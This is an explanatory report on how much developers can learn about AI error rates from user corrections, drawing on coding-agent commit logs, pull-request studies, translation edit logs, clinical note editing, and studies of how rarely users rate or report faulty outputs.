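The researchers start with each file as it was before the session and replay the agent's edits in order. They label every line as already there or written by the agent, and compare the result with the file that the user committed. A line survives only if it is unchanged, so fixing one character in the faulty loop would count against the agent, whereas it would not under Copilot's looser measure of persistence.

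The table shows what happened to the lines that agents wrote. The figures for overwritten lines are what remains after subtracting the other three.

| Outcome | April 2026 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Survived into the commit | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| Agent rewrote the line | 9.3% | 8.1% |
| User overwrote the line | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| User deleted the line | 42.2% | 29.8% |

In the September version, users discarded about eleven lines for every one they overwrote. A deleted line was not necessarily wrong, since the user may have changed plans or decided the feature was not worth having. Some deleted code might have reappeared elsewhere in a different form, but this seems rare. When the researchers checked 100 deletions by hand, they found no trace of the deleted code in 92 of the commits.

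A larger problem is that the collection leaves out some of the worst sessions. If a user abandons everything the agent wrote, there is no commit and the log never becomes public, which makes the survival figure too high. The figures in the table also exclude sessions that the researchers could not match unambiguously to committed code, so they cover 47.7% of the total. The users are early adopters of a new tool who work in public, and about 16% of sessions come from Entire's own repository.

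The rise from 44.3% to 59.4% in five months could reflect new users, projects and agents as well as better models. Baumann and colleagues do not separate these causes, so the rise does not measure how much agents improved. The April version had about 6,000 sessions from 205 repositories, and 85% of the sessions used Claude Code. By September, there were three times as many sessions, and Claude Code's share had fallen to 68.8%.

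The growth of "vibe coding" accounts for little of the increase in code survival. Survival is higher in vibe coding sessions, defined as those where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, and these sessions have become more common. But survival also rose within each type of session, from 59.0% to 65.0% in vibe coding and from 38.2% to 55.9% in collaborative sessions, where the user wrote more of the code.

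### Why more code survives in vibe coding

Part of the gap between 65.0% and 55.9% follows from how vibe coding is defined. If an agent writes 100 lines and the user replaces five of them by hand, the agent has written only 95% of the committed code, so the session counts as collaborative. Sessions in which users make more than a few corrections by hand therefore fall outside the vibe coding group.

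Deletions do not have this effect, because removing an agent's lines without writing new ones does not lower the agent's share of the commit. In the April version, deletions accounted for most of the gap. Users deleted 46.9% of the agent's lines in collaborative sessions and 30.9% in vibe coding. Baumann and colleagues suggest that a higher share of lines may have survived in vibe coding because the agent's output suited the task better or because users examined it less closely.

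Users kept the most code from vibe-coded sessions, but that code also had the most security warnings per line. The researchers ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known types of security weakness, on each project before and after every commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 warnings per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.15 for collaborative commits and 0.12 for commits that people wrote alone. A warning is not proof of an exploitable flaw, and a single rule about automated build settings produced a third of the warnings. A developer who treated code survival as a measure of quality would still have ranked the types of session in the wrong order, at least on security.

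### Objections in words and silent edits

Users often correct a coding agent in their next message, which the agent's developer can see without the commits. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to label these follow-up messages as corrections ("you changed the wrong file"), rejections ("undo that"), reports of failure ("it's still crashing") or none of these. In Claude Code sessions, users objected in one of these ways in 45.7% of turns, where a turn is one user message and the agent's response. They interrupted the agent while it was working in another 4.5%.

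This is very different from the ChatGPT conversations that Potts and Sudhof studied, in which users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of failures. One percentage is a share of turns and the other a share of failures, but people may also speak up more when they use coding agents. Describing a mistake in a change across six files may be quicker than fixing it by hand, and the agent can't fix a mistake it hasn't been told about. This could also explain why users overwrote so few lines themselves.

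Objections are not a count of errors, though, because the label for corrections also covers users who changed their minds about what they wanted. On 100 messages that people had labelled, the model was right 79% of the time about whether the user was objecting at all. Objections were especially common in work on user interfaces, at 74%, perhaps because a misplaced button is obvious as soon as the page loads, while a loop that skips the last customer in a list is much harder to notice.

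The silent edits are harder to count. Users deleted or overwrote 32.5% of the agent's lines in the September version, so silent removals cannot exceed that share in the sessions analysed. Some of those deletions must have followed a message such as "I don't want that", but the published figures do not link deletions to messages. By contrast, agents usually rewrote their own lines because a user had objected, so most of that 8.1% would have left a trace in the conversation.

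Even when a user objects in plain words, the developer may not learn that the output failed. Unless someone searches the logs for such messages, as Cursor does, the session looks like a success that took a few more turns.

### Revisions to pull requests

Studies of pull requests start after most of these corrections are over. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 567 requests from early 2025 whose descriptions included the phrase "Generated with Claude Code". Project maintainers merged 83.8% of them, and 54.9% of the merged requests went in without revision. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 364 merged requests from five agents by hand. They found neither a round of feedback and revision nor any commits by a reviewer in 79.1% of them.

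| | Watanabe and colleagues | Peralta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Merged requests | 475, all from Claude Code | 364: 167 from OpenAI Codex, 107 from Devin, 49 from Copilot, 33 from Cursor, 8 from Claude Code |
| Projects | At least 10 stars on GitHub | At least 500 stars on GitHub |
| Requests without human comments | Included | Excluded |
| Test for "no revision" | The request contains a single commit | No reviewer feedback that led to agent revisions, and no reviewer commits |
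| Share that passed | 54.9% | 79.1% |

The two tests can give opposite results for the same request. If a programmer submits an agent's code, notices a faulty loop an hour later and adds a commit to fix it, the request fails the test that Watanabe and colleagues used but passes the other because no reviewer was involved. Both tests would miss the repair if the programmer replaced the original commit with a corrected one, which Git allows.

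The mix of agents matters at least as much. Only 1 of the 167 Codex requests showed any reviewer involvement, compared with 29 of the 49 from Copilot. Without Codex, the share with no visible revision falls from 79% to 62%. The sample includes only eight Claude Code requests, so the study provides almost no evidence about the agent that Watanabe and colleagues examined.

Codex's clean record may reflect how people use it. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, note that a developer starts a Codex task and reviews the result before opening the pull request. Any repairs made during that review are missing from the record. Copilot's agent works on issues that developers assign to it, so more of the checking may take place in the pull request, where researchers can see it. Two agents that make the same number of mistakes could therefore have very different revision rates.

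Some of the visible revisions appear to be repairs. Of the 214 Claude Code pull requests that changed before merging, 102 included a bug fix, which is 21% of all merged requests. In one case, a reviewer made the program stop after certain file errors instead of issuing a warning and continuing. If all these fixes were to the agent's own code, about one in five merged requests were submitted with a fault that somebody noticed before the merge. The true error rate would be higher, because this figure omits faults that programmers fixed before submitting and faults that nobody noticed.

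Other revisions had nothing to do with errors. Some raised a version number for a new release, and 15% of the revised requests gained new features. Claude was credited as a co-author in 41% of the revised requests, so a revision was often another round of work with the agent. Programmers also revise code they write without an agent. Watanabe and colleagues found that 58.5% of the same programmers' merged requests written without an agent had a single commit, not significantly different from the 54.9% for agent-assisted requests.

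Reviewers often reject an agent's work without saying why, as they did for 59 of the 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests. Peralta and colleagues also examined 353 rejected pull requests and found clear evidence of a fault by the agent in 36%. Another 31% failed for reasons such as duplicating other work, and the remaining third had no clear reason for rejection. A developer could not safely count rejections as errors or merges as successes.

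Code attributed to an agent may be partly or wholly human work. Rahman and colleagues audited 325 merged requests that a widely used dataset attributes to agents. The agent had made all the substantive code changes in 67% of them, the agent and a person had each made some in 22%, and a person had made them all in 6%. These figures cover only contributions visible in the commits, so they leave out corrections people made before committing the code.

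### How long merged code stays unchanged

Researchers can measure how long merged code lasts before somebody changes it. Rahman and colleagues followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects for at least five months. They compared agents' lines with human lines in the same project using a hazard ratio, which is the rate at which agents' lines change at any given moment divided by the rate for human lines. A ratio below 1 means that agents' lines tend to last longer.

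The ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93) when every pull request had equal weight. When every line had equal weight, it was 0.91 (0.69 to 1.20), so the difference was not significant. By the end of 2025, people or agents had changed 28.0% of the lines agents wrote and 34.5% of the lines humans wrote.

An example in the paper shows why weighting can matter. A project has 100 human pull requests, one of which adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later. The other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody changes afterward. Counted by line, 91% of the human code has changed. If each request gets equal weight, the figure is only 1%. Both figures are correct, but the 91% comes from a single large request, so the 1% better describes a typical one.

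*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) lists several conflicting findings by other teams about how agents' code fares after a merge. Popescu and colleagues found that human lines lasted longer than those of every agent they studied. Xia and Miller found that human and agent code lasted about equally long, but that agents' code needed more bug fixes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the odds of a pull request needing a fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents as for humans.

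Rahman and colleagues tested how much of this disagreement came from the methods by analyzing their own data again in 88 ways, varying nine choices such as how to follow a line when it moves and what counts as a change. For Copilot and other agents that work under a developer's supervision, the agents' code tended to last longer, and the choices changed the size of the difference but almost never its direction.

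For Devin, which developers use more independently, the result depended on the analysis choices. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 versions of the analysis found that Devin's code changed sooner than human code when every line was treated as independent. But one clean-up commit can alter thousands of lines, so those lines are not independent evidence. When the researchers accounted for this by grouping lines by project, only 3 of the 22 versions found a difference, no more than after randomly shuffling the labels. In comparisons within projects, no version found a difference.

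Seemingly minor decisions about method also had large effects. Projects often contain copies of other people's code or files that a program generates, and replacing such a file changes all its lines at once. When these files were included, the share of human-written lines that had been changed rose from 30% to 50%, counting every line equally, while the agents' share stayed at 23%. In the January study, a keyword search used to classify the reasons for changes looked for "auth", as in "authentication", to identify security work. When the search accepted parts of words, it also matched "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to commit messages, and the share of changes to agents' code classed as testing or security work rose from 4% to 30%.

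These results track code only after it is merged, when the programmer and reviewers have already made any corrections, so they don't measure errors in the agents' drafts. Merged code that nobody changes may still be faulty, and code is often changed for reasons other than faults. Rahman and colleagues classed only 36% of the commits that changed agents' lines as bug fixes, compared with 33% for human lines. People made most of the changes to agents' code, so the agent's developer would learn of many of them only by following the project's history.

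### Reverts at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. By the end, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly.

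Over the same period, the share of requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews became much more common. If the decline in human review had let many more seriously broken changes through, reverts should have risen. He et al. reasonably take the flat revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that it misses many defects.

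Programmers usually revert a change only when the project is better off without it. If a feature has one faulty loop, they would normally keep the feature and commit a one-character fix, which leaves the revert count unchanged. If 100 of 1,000 merged pull requests are faulty, and programmers revert 5, patch 60 and never notice the faults in the other 35, the revert rate is 0.5%. If the number of faulty requests doubled and programmers patched all the additional ones, the rate would still be 0.5%.

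Small repairs would be more likely to show up among bug fixes, which did increase. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, each developer submitted 2.6 times as many bug-fix requests as before, compared with 1.8 times as many requests overall. They had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether these fixes repaired new AI-written code or cleared a backlog of older faults.

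The study checked what developers submitted in the week or two after an AI-written pull request was merged. The author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix in the same repository than with a new feature. However, the check covered only the original author, so it would have missed a repair by a colleague. It also did not identify which files the later request changed, so it would have missed a repair that the author included in the next feature.

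## Edit logs from translation companies and hospitals

Many translation companies and hospitals keep the machine's draft along with the final text, and sometimes the time the correction took, whereas code repositories rarely preserve what an agent wrote before the programmer corrected it. These edit logs come from paid work by professionals and can run to millions of words. They show how much a developer could learn about its system's error rate if it received every silent correction.

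### Translated's time to edit

Translated, a translation company in Rome, builds its own translation models and hires freelancers to correct machine output. Since 2011, it has used "time to edit" as its standard measure of machine translation quality. Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* defines this as the time a translator spends checking and correcting a segment, divided by the number of words in the segment. If a translator spends 30 seconds on a 15-word sentence, the time to edit is 2 seconds per word.

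The company prefers this measure to counting changes because a correction that takes a lot of thought may need very little typing.

Translated (2022) announced in December 2022 that the measure had been falling for years. According to The Next Web (2023), it fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 seconds, and at that rate would reach 1 second in around five years. Translated calls that point "singularity", when a top translator would take no longer to check a machine's translation than a colleague's translation that needed no changes.

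The announcement drew on records of more than 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers, but the company calculated the trend from only some of those records and does not say how many. Several of its exclusions affect what the trend can show about errors.

| What Translated left out | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Sentences that the translator did not edit | Removes correct drafts, but also faulty drafts whose errors the translator missed |
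| Sentences that took more than 10 seconds per word | Removes interruptions, but also errors that took a long time to resolve |
| Jobs not delivered at a high level of quality | May remove some of the most careless editing |
| Target languages other than English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese | Limits the trend to languages that machines handle well |
| Large customers' jobs | Removes work with customized models, where editing was much faster than average |

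Because of the first exclusion, time to edit doesn't measure how many drafts needed correcting. If a new engine doubled the share of sentences that were right the first time, the calculation would exclude those sentences, and the average could stay the same.

Translated has not published a newer value with its recent models. Its *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft* describes a decline lasting more than a decade and calls the measure "a proxy for quality", but gives no figure. The company's July 2026 announcement, *Introducing Lara 3*, uses blind human evaluations instead. OKDIARIO's March 2026 article *This singularity could arrive in just four years* still gives the value as about 2 seconds. If the decline had continued in a straight line, the value would be a little over 1.1 seconds by the end of 2026.

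### Why editing time can fall

Translators may edit faster because the drafts contain fewer errors or because the translators check them less carefully. Suppose a draft contains a wrong legal term and a misplaced comma. A translator who fixes only the comma will finish sooner than one who fixes both, and the shorter editing time will make the draft look better than it is.

Translated says the quality of its delivered translations has not changed significantly. The company measures quality in errors per 1,000 words. At the time of the announcement, raw machine translations had about 50, a top translator's review reduced that to about 10, and a second professional reduced it to 5. The first reviewer therefore removed about 80% of the errors and the second only half of the rest, probably because the remaining errors were harder to spot.

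But if drafts improved and delivered quality stayed the same, translators must have removed a smaller share of the errors, as users did in the earlier example of a better model.

This could happen even if translators stayed just as careful. If an early engine made 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones per 1,000 words, and translators fixed all the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, 10 would remain. If a later engine made 40 obvious errors and the same 10 subtle ones, equally careful translators would still leave 10 but finish sooner. However, the later engine might instead make 45 obvious errors and 5 subtle ones, and hurried translators might miss 5 of each. Both cases have 50 errors before editing and 10 after, so these totals can't show whether translators became less careful.

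Translated also says that the time translators spend on perfect translations has remained stable. The company uses this to argue that improvements in its editing software had little effect, but it also suggests that translators were not rushing everything. The evidence would be stronger if the company published the figures. Translators might also trust machine drafts more while still checking some texts as carefully as before. The company warns of a "fluency trap", in which an editor overlooks a serious mistake because the sentence around it reads well.

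Editing time fell in an almost straight line, although Translated had expected a drop with each major new model. The data came first from Google's statistical system, then from its neural system, and later mostly from ModernMT, which Translated introduced in 2018 and which adapts to translators' corrections. The company suggests that translators adopted the new systems at different times, which would smooth out the drops. Gradual changes in how translators worked could have the same effect.

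Better engines probably account for much of the decline, since the industry moved from statistical to neural translation during this period. But the 43% fall in editing time does not show whether, or by how much, errors fell.

Errors per 1,000 words is a more direct measure, because people count the errors in the raw draft. Translated's *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities* says the company regularly has people score its Lara model this way, and Translated's *The Power of Languages* gives an error rate of 2.4 per 1,000 words. That is lower than the 5 Translated had reported for text reviewed by two professionals, although the texts and counting rules may differ. The company could obtain the 2.4 figure without an edit log.

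### Speed and edit distance at TranslateMedia

A developer may have only a count of edits. Terribile (2023), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, tested whether such a count also reflects the time translators needed, using records from TranslateMedia, another translation company. The records cover 879 linguists and 11 language pairs from January 2019 to mid-June 2021, and include almost 24 million words of post-edited text and 66 million words that people translated without a machine draft.

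The company's software recorded words per hour, leaving out any pause of more than two minutes, including time spent on research. It also calculated edit distance, here the number of characters changed as a percentage of the text. Terribile compared the two measures across 12,641 post-editing jobs using Kendall's tau, which shows how closely two rankings agree, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

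For changes to the machine's output, the correlation was −0.367. Among untied pairs of jobs, the one with more editing was also slower about 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The relationship was weakest for English to Swedish (−0.268) and strongest for English to Italian (−0.440).

When Terribile also counted changes to translation memory suggestions and repeated sentences, the overall figure dropped to −0.191, or about 60% of pairs. For English to Polish, the relationship was slightly positive. One possible reason is that the software locks exact matches from the translation memory, so they add words to the job but can't be edited.

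Some translation companies use edit distance to set translators' pay. Terribile's results don't support this, since two jobs with the same amount of editing can take very different amounts of time. The practice could also distort the edit log, because a translator who earns more for heavier editing has a reason to make unnecessary changes.

Speed also depends heavily on the translator. Among the middle half of linguists, average speeds differed by up to 616 words an hour for post-editing and 394 for translation from scratch. A developer that saw editing times fall would have to check whether the work had gone to faster translators.

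Averages can also hide what happened in most jobs. From English to Polish, post-editing appeared to be 18% faster than translating from scratch. Without the unusually fast jobs, about 11% of the total, it was 4% slower. The fastest recorded speed, 9,721 words an hour, was almost certainly a timing error, because it is close to the most that anyone could read in both languages and that translator also changed almost a fifth of the text. In its published method, Translated removes unusually slow sentences but mentions no limit for implausibly fast ones.

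After the first translator finished, a second linguist revised the text. Revisers worked 38% faster on post-edited texts than on texts translated from scratch, although the company required the same quality and paid the same rate for both. Terribile suggests that the post-edited texts may have been better or easier, or that revisers may have taken less care because they had a lower opinion of post-editing. The records contain no independent count of errors, so they leave open the same question as Translated's data.

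### Dictated notes checked against the recording

Hospitals used machine drafts long before chatbots. In one common arrangement, a physician dictated a note, speech recognition software transcribed it, a transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that 144 physicians at two American health systems dictated in 2016.

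The researchers had the original recording of each note. A medical or pharmacy student replayed it at different speeds and wrote an accurate transcript, checking unclear passages against the patient's records. The researchers then compared all three versions of the note with this transcript, so they could count errors that both the transcriptionist and the physician had missed.

| | Software's draft | After the transcriptionist | Signed by the physician |
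|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 words | 7.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Total errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |
| Notes with at least one error | 96% | 58% | 42% |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 64% | 15% | 8% |

A developer that judged the software by the signed notes would have underestimated its error rate by a factor of about 25. The software is now old, so the 7.4% rate is weak evidence about current systems, but few later studies measure every stage of correction as completely.

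Transcriptionists reduced the number of errors by 94%, and physicians reduced the remainder by 29%, but physicians cut clinically significant errors by about half. One such error appeared in a signed note, which mentioned a "grown mass" where the physician had said "groin mass".

The edits alone would have given a much less accurate measure of the software's errors. Transcriptionists made stylistic changes to 83% of the notes and physicians to 33%. Physicians also added information to 27% of the notes, but those additions don't show that the software misheard anything.

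Some physicians apparently signed notes without reading them closely. When transcriptionists could not understand a passage, they left a blank for the physician to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained blanks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many blanks physicians filled in, so we can't calculate a detection rate. But a physician who overlooks an obvious gap will probably also overlook a plausible wrong word.

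The error count is probably somewhat low, even with the recordings. Two people independently annotated 33 of the note versions and marked 329 errors between them, but only 171 of those were marked by both. Most of the others were minor changes to ordinary words.

### Edits and ratings in the UC Davis pilot

An AI scribe listens to a conversation between a physician and a patient and drafts the clinic note. Its drafts are harder to check than dictated notes because the software must also leave out parts of the conversation. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024, in which 31 physicians used a scribe to draft 7,545 notes.

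The vendor measured how much physicians had changed each note by dividing the number of words they had inserted, deleted or replaced by the number of words in the final note, a measure similar to HTER. Because of technical problems, these figures were available for only 960 notes. Physicians had changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

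Physicians also rated 356 drafts from their own visits for four kinds of error:

- Omissions, where the draft left out something the physician would have included, appeared in 18% of the drafts.
- Hallucinations, where the scribe made something up, appeared in 11.5%.
- Accidental inclusions, where the draft misattributed or wrongly included something from the conversation, appeared in 9.3%.
- Bias that might lead to unfair treatment appeared in 1.1%.

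They scored each error's potential for harm from 0 to 5, assuming nobody corrected it. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error scored 4 or 5. If that share held for the whole pilot, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have contained such an error.

The vendor's figures could easily miss these errors. One draft included a mistaken instruction for the patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain. A physician could remove that instruction from a 500-word note by deleting about five words. That would count as a 1% change, so the note would look much better than average.

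Physicians also changed many notes that may have had nothing wrong with them. They edited 85% of the notes for which the vendor had data, but reported a potentially harmful problem in only 32% of the drafts they rated. The gap was largest for ear, nose and throat specialists.

| Specialty | Drafts rated | Lowest quality score (out of 4) | Notes with edit data | Median share of words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
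| Family practice | 182 | 1.8 | 571 | 8.3% |
| Internal medicine | 115 | 1.4 | 364 | 9.5% |
| Ear, nose and throat | 26 | 4.0 | 21 | 34.4% |
| Pediatrics | 18 | 3.0 | 4 | 22.4% |

Every ear, nose and throat draft received a perfect score, but the specialists in that field changed about four times as much text as family physicians did. A vendor that ranked specialties by edit rate would have concluded that its scribe performed worst in ear, nose and throat, even though physicians found no errors in those drafts.

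This comparison can suggest a problem but can't measure it, because the two samples were not matched. The 26 rated drafts and the 21 notes with edit data may not have been the same notes, and only three ear, nose and throat specialists took part. The specialists may have rearranged the text or rewritten it in their preferred style, which the survey did not count as an error. They may also have rated the drafts leniently. If they had been adding missing facts, they should have reported omissions.

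The ratings probably understate the true error rate as well. Physicians could report only the errors they noticed, and nobody checked the drafts against a recording. Physicians usually completed the rating within a few hours of the visit, but they still had to remember what the patient had said. Omissions are particularly hard to find because there is no wrong word to notice, as O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in the review *For the record*.

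Taylor and colleagues recommend that hospitals monitor both heavily edited and untouched notes, since a change in either could mean physicians are reviewing less carefully. The health system is also investigating how well the vendor's figures match physicians' ratings, which would require having both for the same notes.

### What clinicians change in AI-drafted notes

A developer could look at the content of edits instead of counting them. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this with 200 edited notes from the University of California, Irvine. The notes came from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties, who used AI scribes from two vendors. The researchers grouped the changes into 713 edit units, each containing the fewest neighbouring sentences needed to show a change in full, and labelled what the clinician had altered.

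| Content of the edit | Share of edit units |
|---|---|
| Procedures, tests and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Terminology and abbreviations | 11.6% |
| Certainty and tone | 7.2% |

The shares total more than 100% because one unit could have several labels. Most edits concerned medical facts, so clinicians may have made few preferential edits, whereas the translation students changed a lot of correct text.

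But the labels describe the subject of an edit, not whether the draft was wrong. For example, one clinician changed "cramping" to "cramping at night", which counts as an edit to a symptom. The scribe may have missed an important detail, or the clinician may have wanted a fuller description. Clinicians also often shortened and rearranged text, but the researchers had no separate label for those changes, so deleting a repeated mention of a blood test would count as an edit about tests even if the draft was accurate.

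By contrast, edits about certainty were rare and often tiny, but some changed the meaning of a diagnosis. Clinicians replaced "due to" with "likely due to", and "no retinal or optic nerve disease" with "no obvious retinal or optic nerve disease".

Guo and colleagues had no recordings and did not check whether the drafts or the final notes were correct. They also studied only notes that clinicians had edited, so the results do not cover errors in unedited notes. The eight people coding the edits reached only moderate agreement, even with a detailed set of labels. A vendor can use the study to see which parts of its notes clinicians change most, such as medication doses and details of tests, and therefore where to look for errors. To count the errors, someone would have to compare the drafts with the conversations, as Zhou and colleagues did with dictation.

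### AI drafts compared with replies that physicians wrote

Some studies that claim to measure editing do not observe anyone editing. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-drafted replies to patients with replies that clinicians had written themselves. The researchers, at Dartmouth College, had about 146,000 conversations from a hospital's patient portal. They trained models on most of these and tested the drafts on sets of 100 to 300 messages.

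Their method splits the clinician's reply into sentences, and a language model searches the AI draft for matching content. Content found only in the reply counts as something the clinician would have to add, and content found only in the draft as something the clinician would delete. The final score combines the share of the reply that the draft covers with the share of the draft that the reply supports.

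The best models scored 0.25 to 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a reduction of 25% to 26% in the clinician's editing. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, the score was 0.24. By this measure, clinicians would have to make about as many changes to a colleague's reply as to drafts from the best models.

The low scores therefore mainly show that there are many acceptable ways to answer a patient, just as there are many correct ways to translate a sentence. A clinician who receives an acceptable draft can keep sentences they would never have written, so the scores don't mean that three quarters of each draft was wrong.

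News coverage blurred this distinction. JUCM's headline, *Clinicians Rewrite Vast Majority of AI-Drafted Portal Messages*, describes something the study did not observe, since the hospital was not using the drafts to answer patients. The university's own summary, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), says that physicians may spend longer editing a reply than writing one, but leaves measuring actual editing time to future work.

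*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of live use by Tai-Seale and colleagues, which covered 10,679 replies to patients. Physicians with access to AI drafts spent more time reading and the same time replying, and their replies were longer. In the study's examples, physicians kept the pleasantries and made substantive changes to the rest. These results show how the drafts affected physicians' work, but not how many contained errors.

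Comparing drafts with independent replies can reveal omissions that an edit log would miss. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions or training did so in 2%. Some of the clinicians had guidance that listed such questions as part of a good reply, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary practice. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux wrote that she constantly felt sick. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A busy physician who started from the draft might have corrected the diet advice without thinking to ask about pregnancy, and the edit log would not have shown the omission.

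## Why users correct an output without reporting it

An edit log records what a user changed, but not why the user didn't report it. The simplest way to measure this underreporting is to look at how often people use the rating buttons in AI products, since most people don't press them even though it takes only a second.

### How rarely users rate an output

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined the logs of a coding assistant that Google's programmers use. Over nine weeks in spring 2025, a sample of 372 programmers sent it about 36,000 messages. They pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down about 200 times, or on 0.6% of turns.

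The same programmers complained far more often in words than through ratings. The researchers had a language model label the tone of each follow-up message, and it marked about 7% of all turns as negative and 1% as positive. That is roughly 2,500 negative messages, and more than nine in ten of them would have had no rating even if every rating had accompanied one. In a small check, the labels matched human judgement for 85% of the negative messages, so mislabelling can't explain the gap. However, a negative message doesn't prove that the output was wrong, because a correct answer can also frustrate someone.

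*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a one-month pilot of an AI assistant at a Brussels hospital, in which 28 physicians rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8%). None of the ratings concerned drafting notes, although this was one of the three most common uses and probably the one in which physicians most often correct text by hand. The hospital then opened the assistant to all its clinicians, and 1,028 people used it over five months, but the volume of feedback fell. People in a pilot know that someone wants their opinion, and that awareness probably fades once the tool becomes routine.

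The ratings that users do submit can make a product look good. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 paper on conversations with Claude, used samples of 42,857 rated interactions from each of two months in late 2024, and about three quarters of the ratings were positive. Among Google's programmers, negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. The products and users differ, so the contrast doesn't prove that people are more positive in ratings than in written feedback, but a developer should not assume that the two would give similar results.

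Public reviews may not reveal error rates either. *Do No Harm?* (2026) compared reviews of 1,000 medical chatbots with four automatic measures of hallucination and found almost no correlation (−0.04 to 0.07). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the numbers of positive and negative reviews both rose almost in step with usage and so mostly measured popularity. The share of reviews that were negative would have been a fairer test.

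### Silence in chat transcripts

Potts and Sudhof found that 79% of failures in ChatGPT conversations drew no overt sign from the user, but this figure depends on how a model labelled the conversations. In the first version of the study, from March 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tagged 168,563 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, with labels such as "goal failure" or "user abandonment". It detected a goal failure in 29,640 conversations, and in 6,582 of those it also detected an explicit sign of trouble, such as a complaint or correction. The study counted the remaining 78% as invisible because the model had detected no such sign.

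For the May revision, a model sorted conversations directly into those with no failure, a visible failure, an invisible failure, or both kinds. The share of conversations with a failure rose from 18% to 63%, while the share of failures that were invisible changed by only one percentage point. The number of failures clearly depends on the labelling method, but under both methods, users did not complain about most of them.

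The two researchers tuned the original labels against 60 conversations they had reviewed by hand. Each then read 100 more alongside the model's analysis and judged the labels good, although seeing the model's answer may have inclined them to agree with it. The revision also reports how well two models agreed, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For the label "invisible", kappa was 0.83 when the models had only the tags, 0.70 when they had both the tags and the conversation, and 0.46 when they had only the conversation, so much of the agreement may have come from the tags.

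The definition of "invisible" includes any error where the user "did not catch it or react to it", and the instructions to the model describe this user as leaving with a false sense of success. That description is wrong for users who noticed the error and fixed it in another program, but the transcripts can't show those repairs.

Users were most likely to react visibly in conversations about software development, which fits the frequent objections in the coding sessions described earlier. Potts and Sudhof suggest that programmers are often experts and can test the result. They worry more about subjects where few users object, since people there may be unable to recognize a mistake.

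Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 368,644 user replies to AI answers that contained something checkable, whether or not the answer was wrong. The replies came from WildChat and a second public collection. A classifier labelled 28.7% of them as asking for support ("Are you sure?") or disputing the answer. It labelled the rest as "accepting", which meant only that the user carried on without a visible check or challenge. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the checks and challenges the classifier found, but the researchers did not measure how many it missed.

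A user who looked up the answer elsewhere, found it wrong and moved on to the next question would also count as having accepted it. Users had reason to look elsewhere, because about 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. A user who wanted to see the evidence usually had to ask for it or leave the chat, and the transcript records only the request.

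### What people say about checking

People describe themselves as more careful than the transcripts suggest. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. When asked in an open question whether they checked AI results, 669 of the 890 who gave a relevant answer (75%) said they did at least sometimes. A quarter of the 890 mentioned comparing the output with other sources, usually through a search engine.

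Among users who checked, common reasons were that they had seen the tools make mistakes, that the task mattered, or that an error would embarrass them at work. Those who didn't check said that they trusted the tool, used it only for trivial things, or found that checking cancelled out the time saved. About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted something they knew, which catches absurd answers but not a wrong but plausible deadline.

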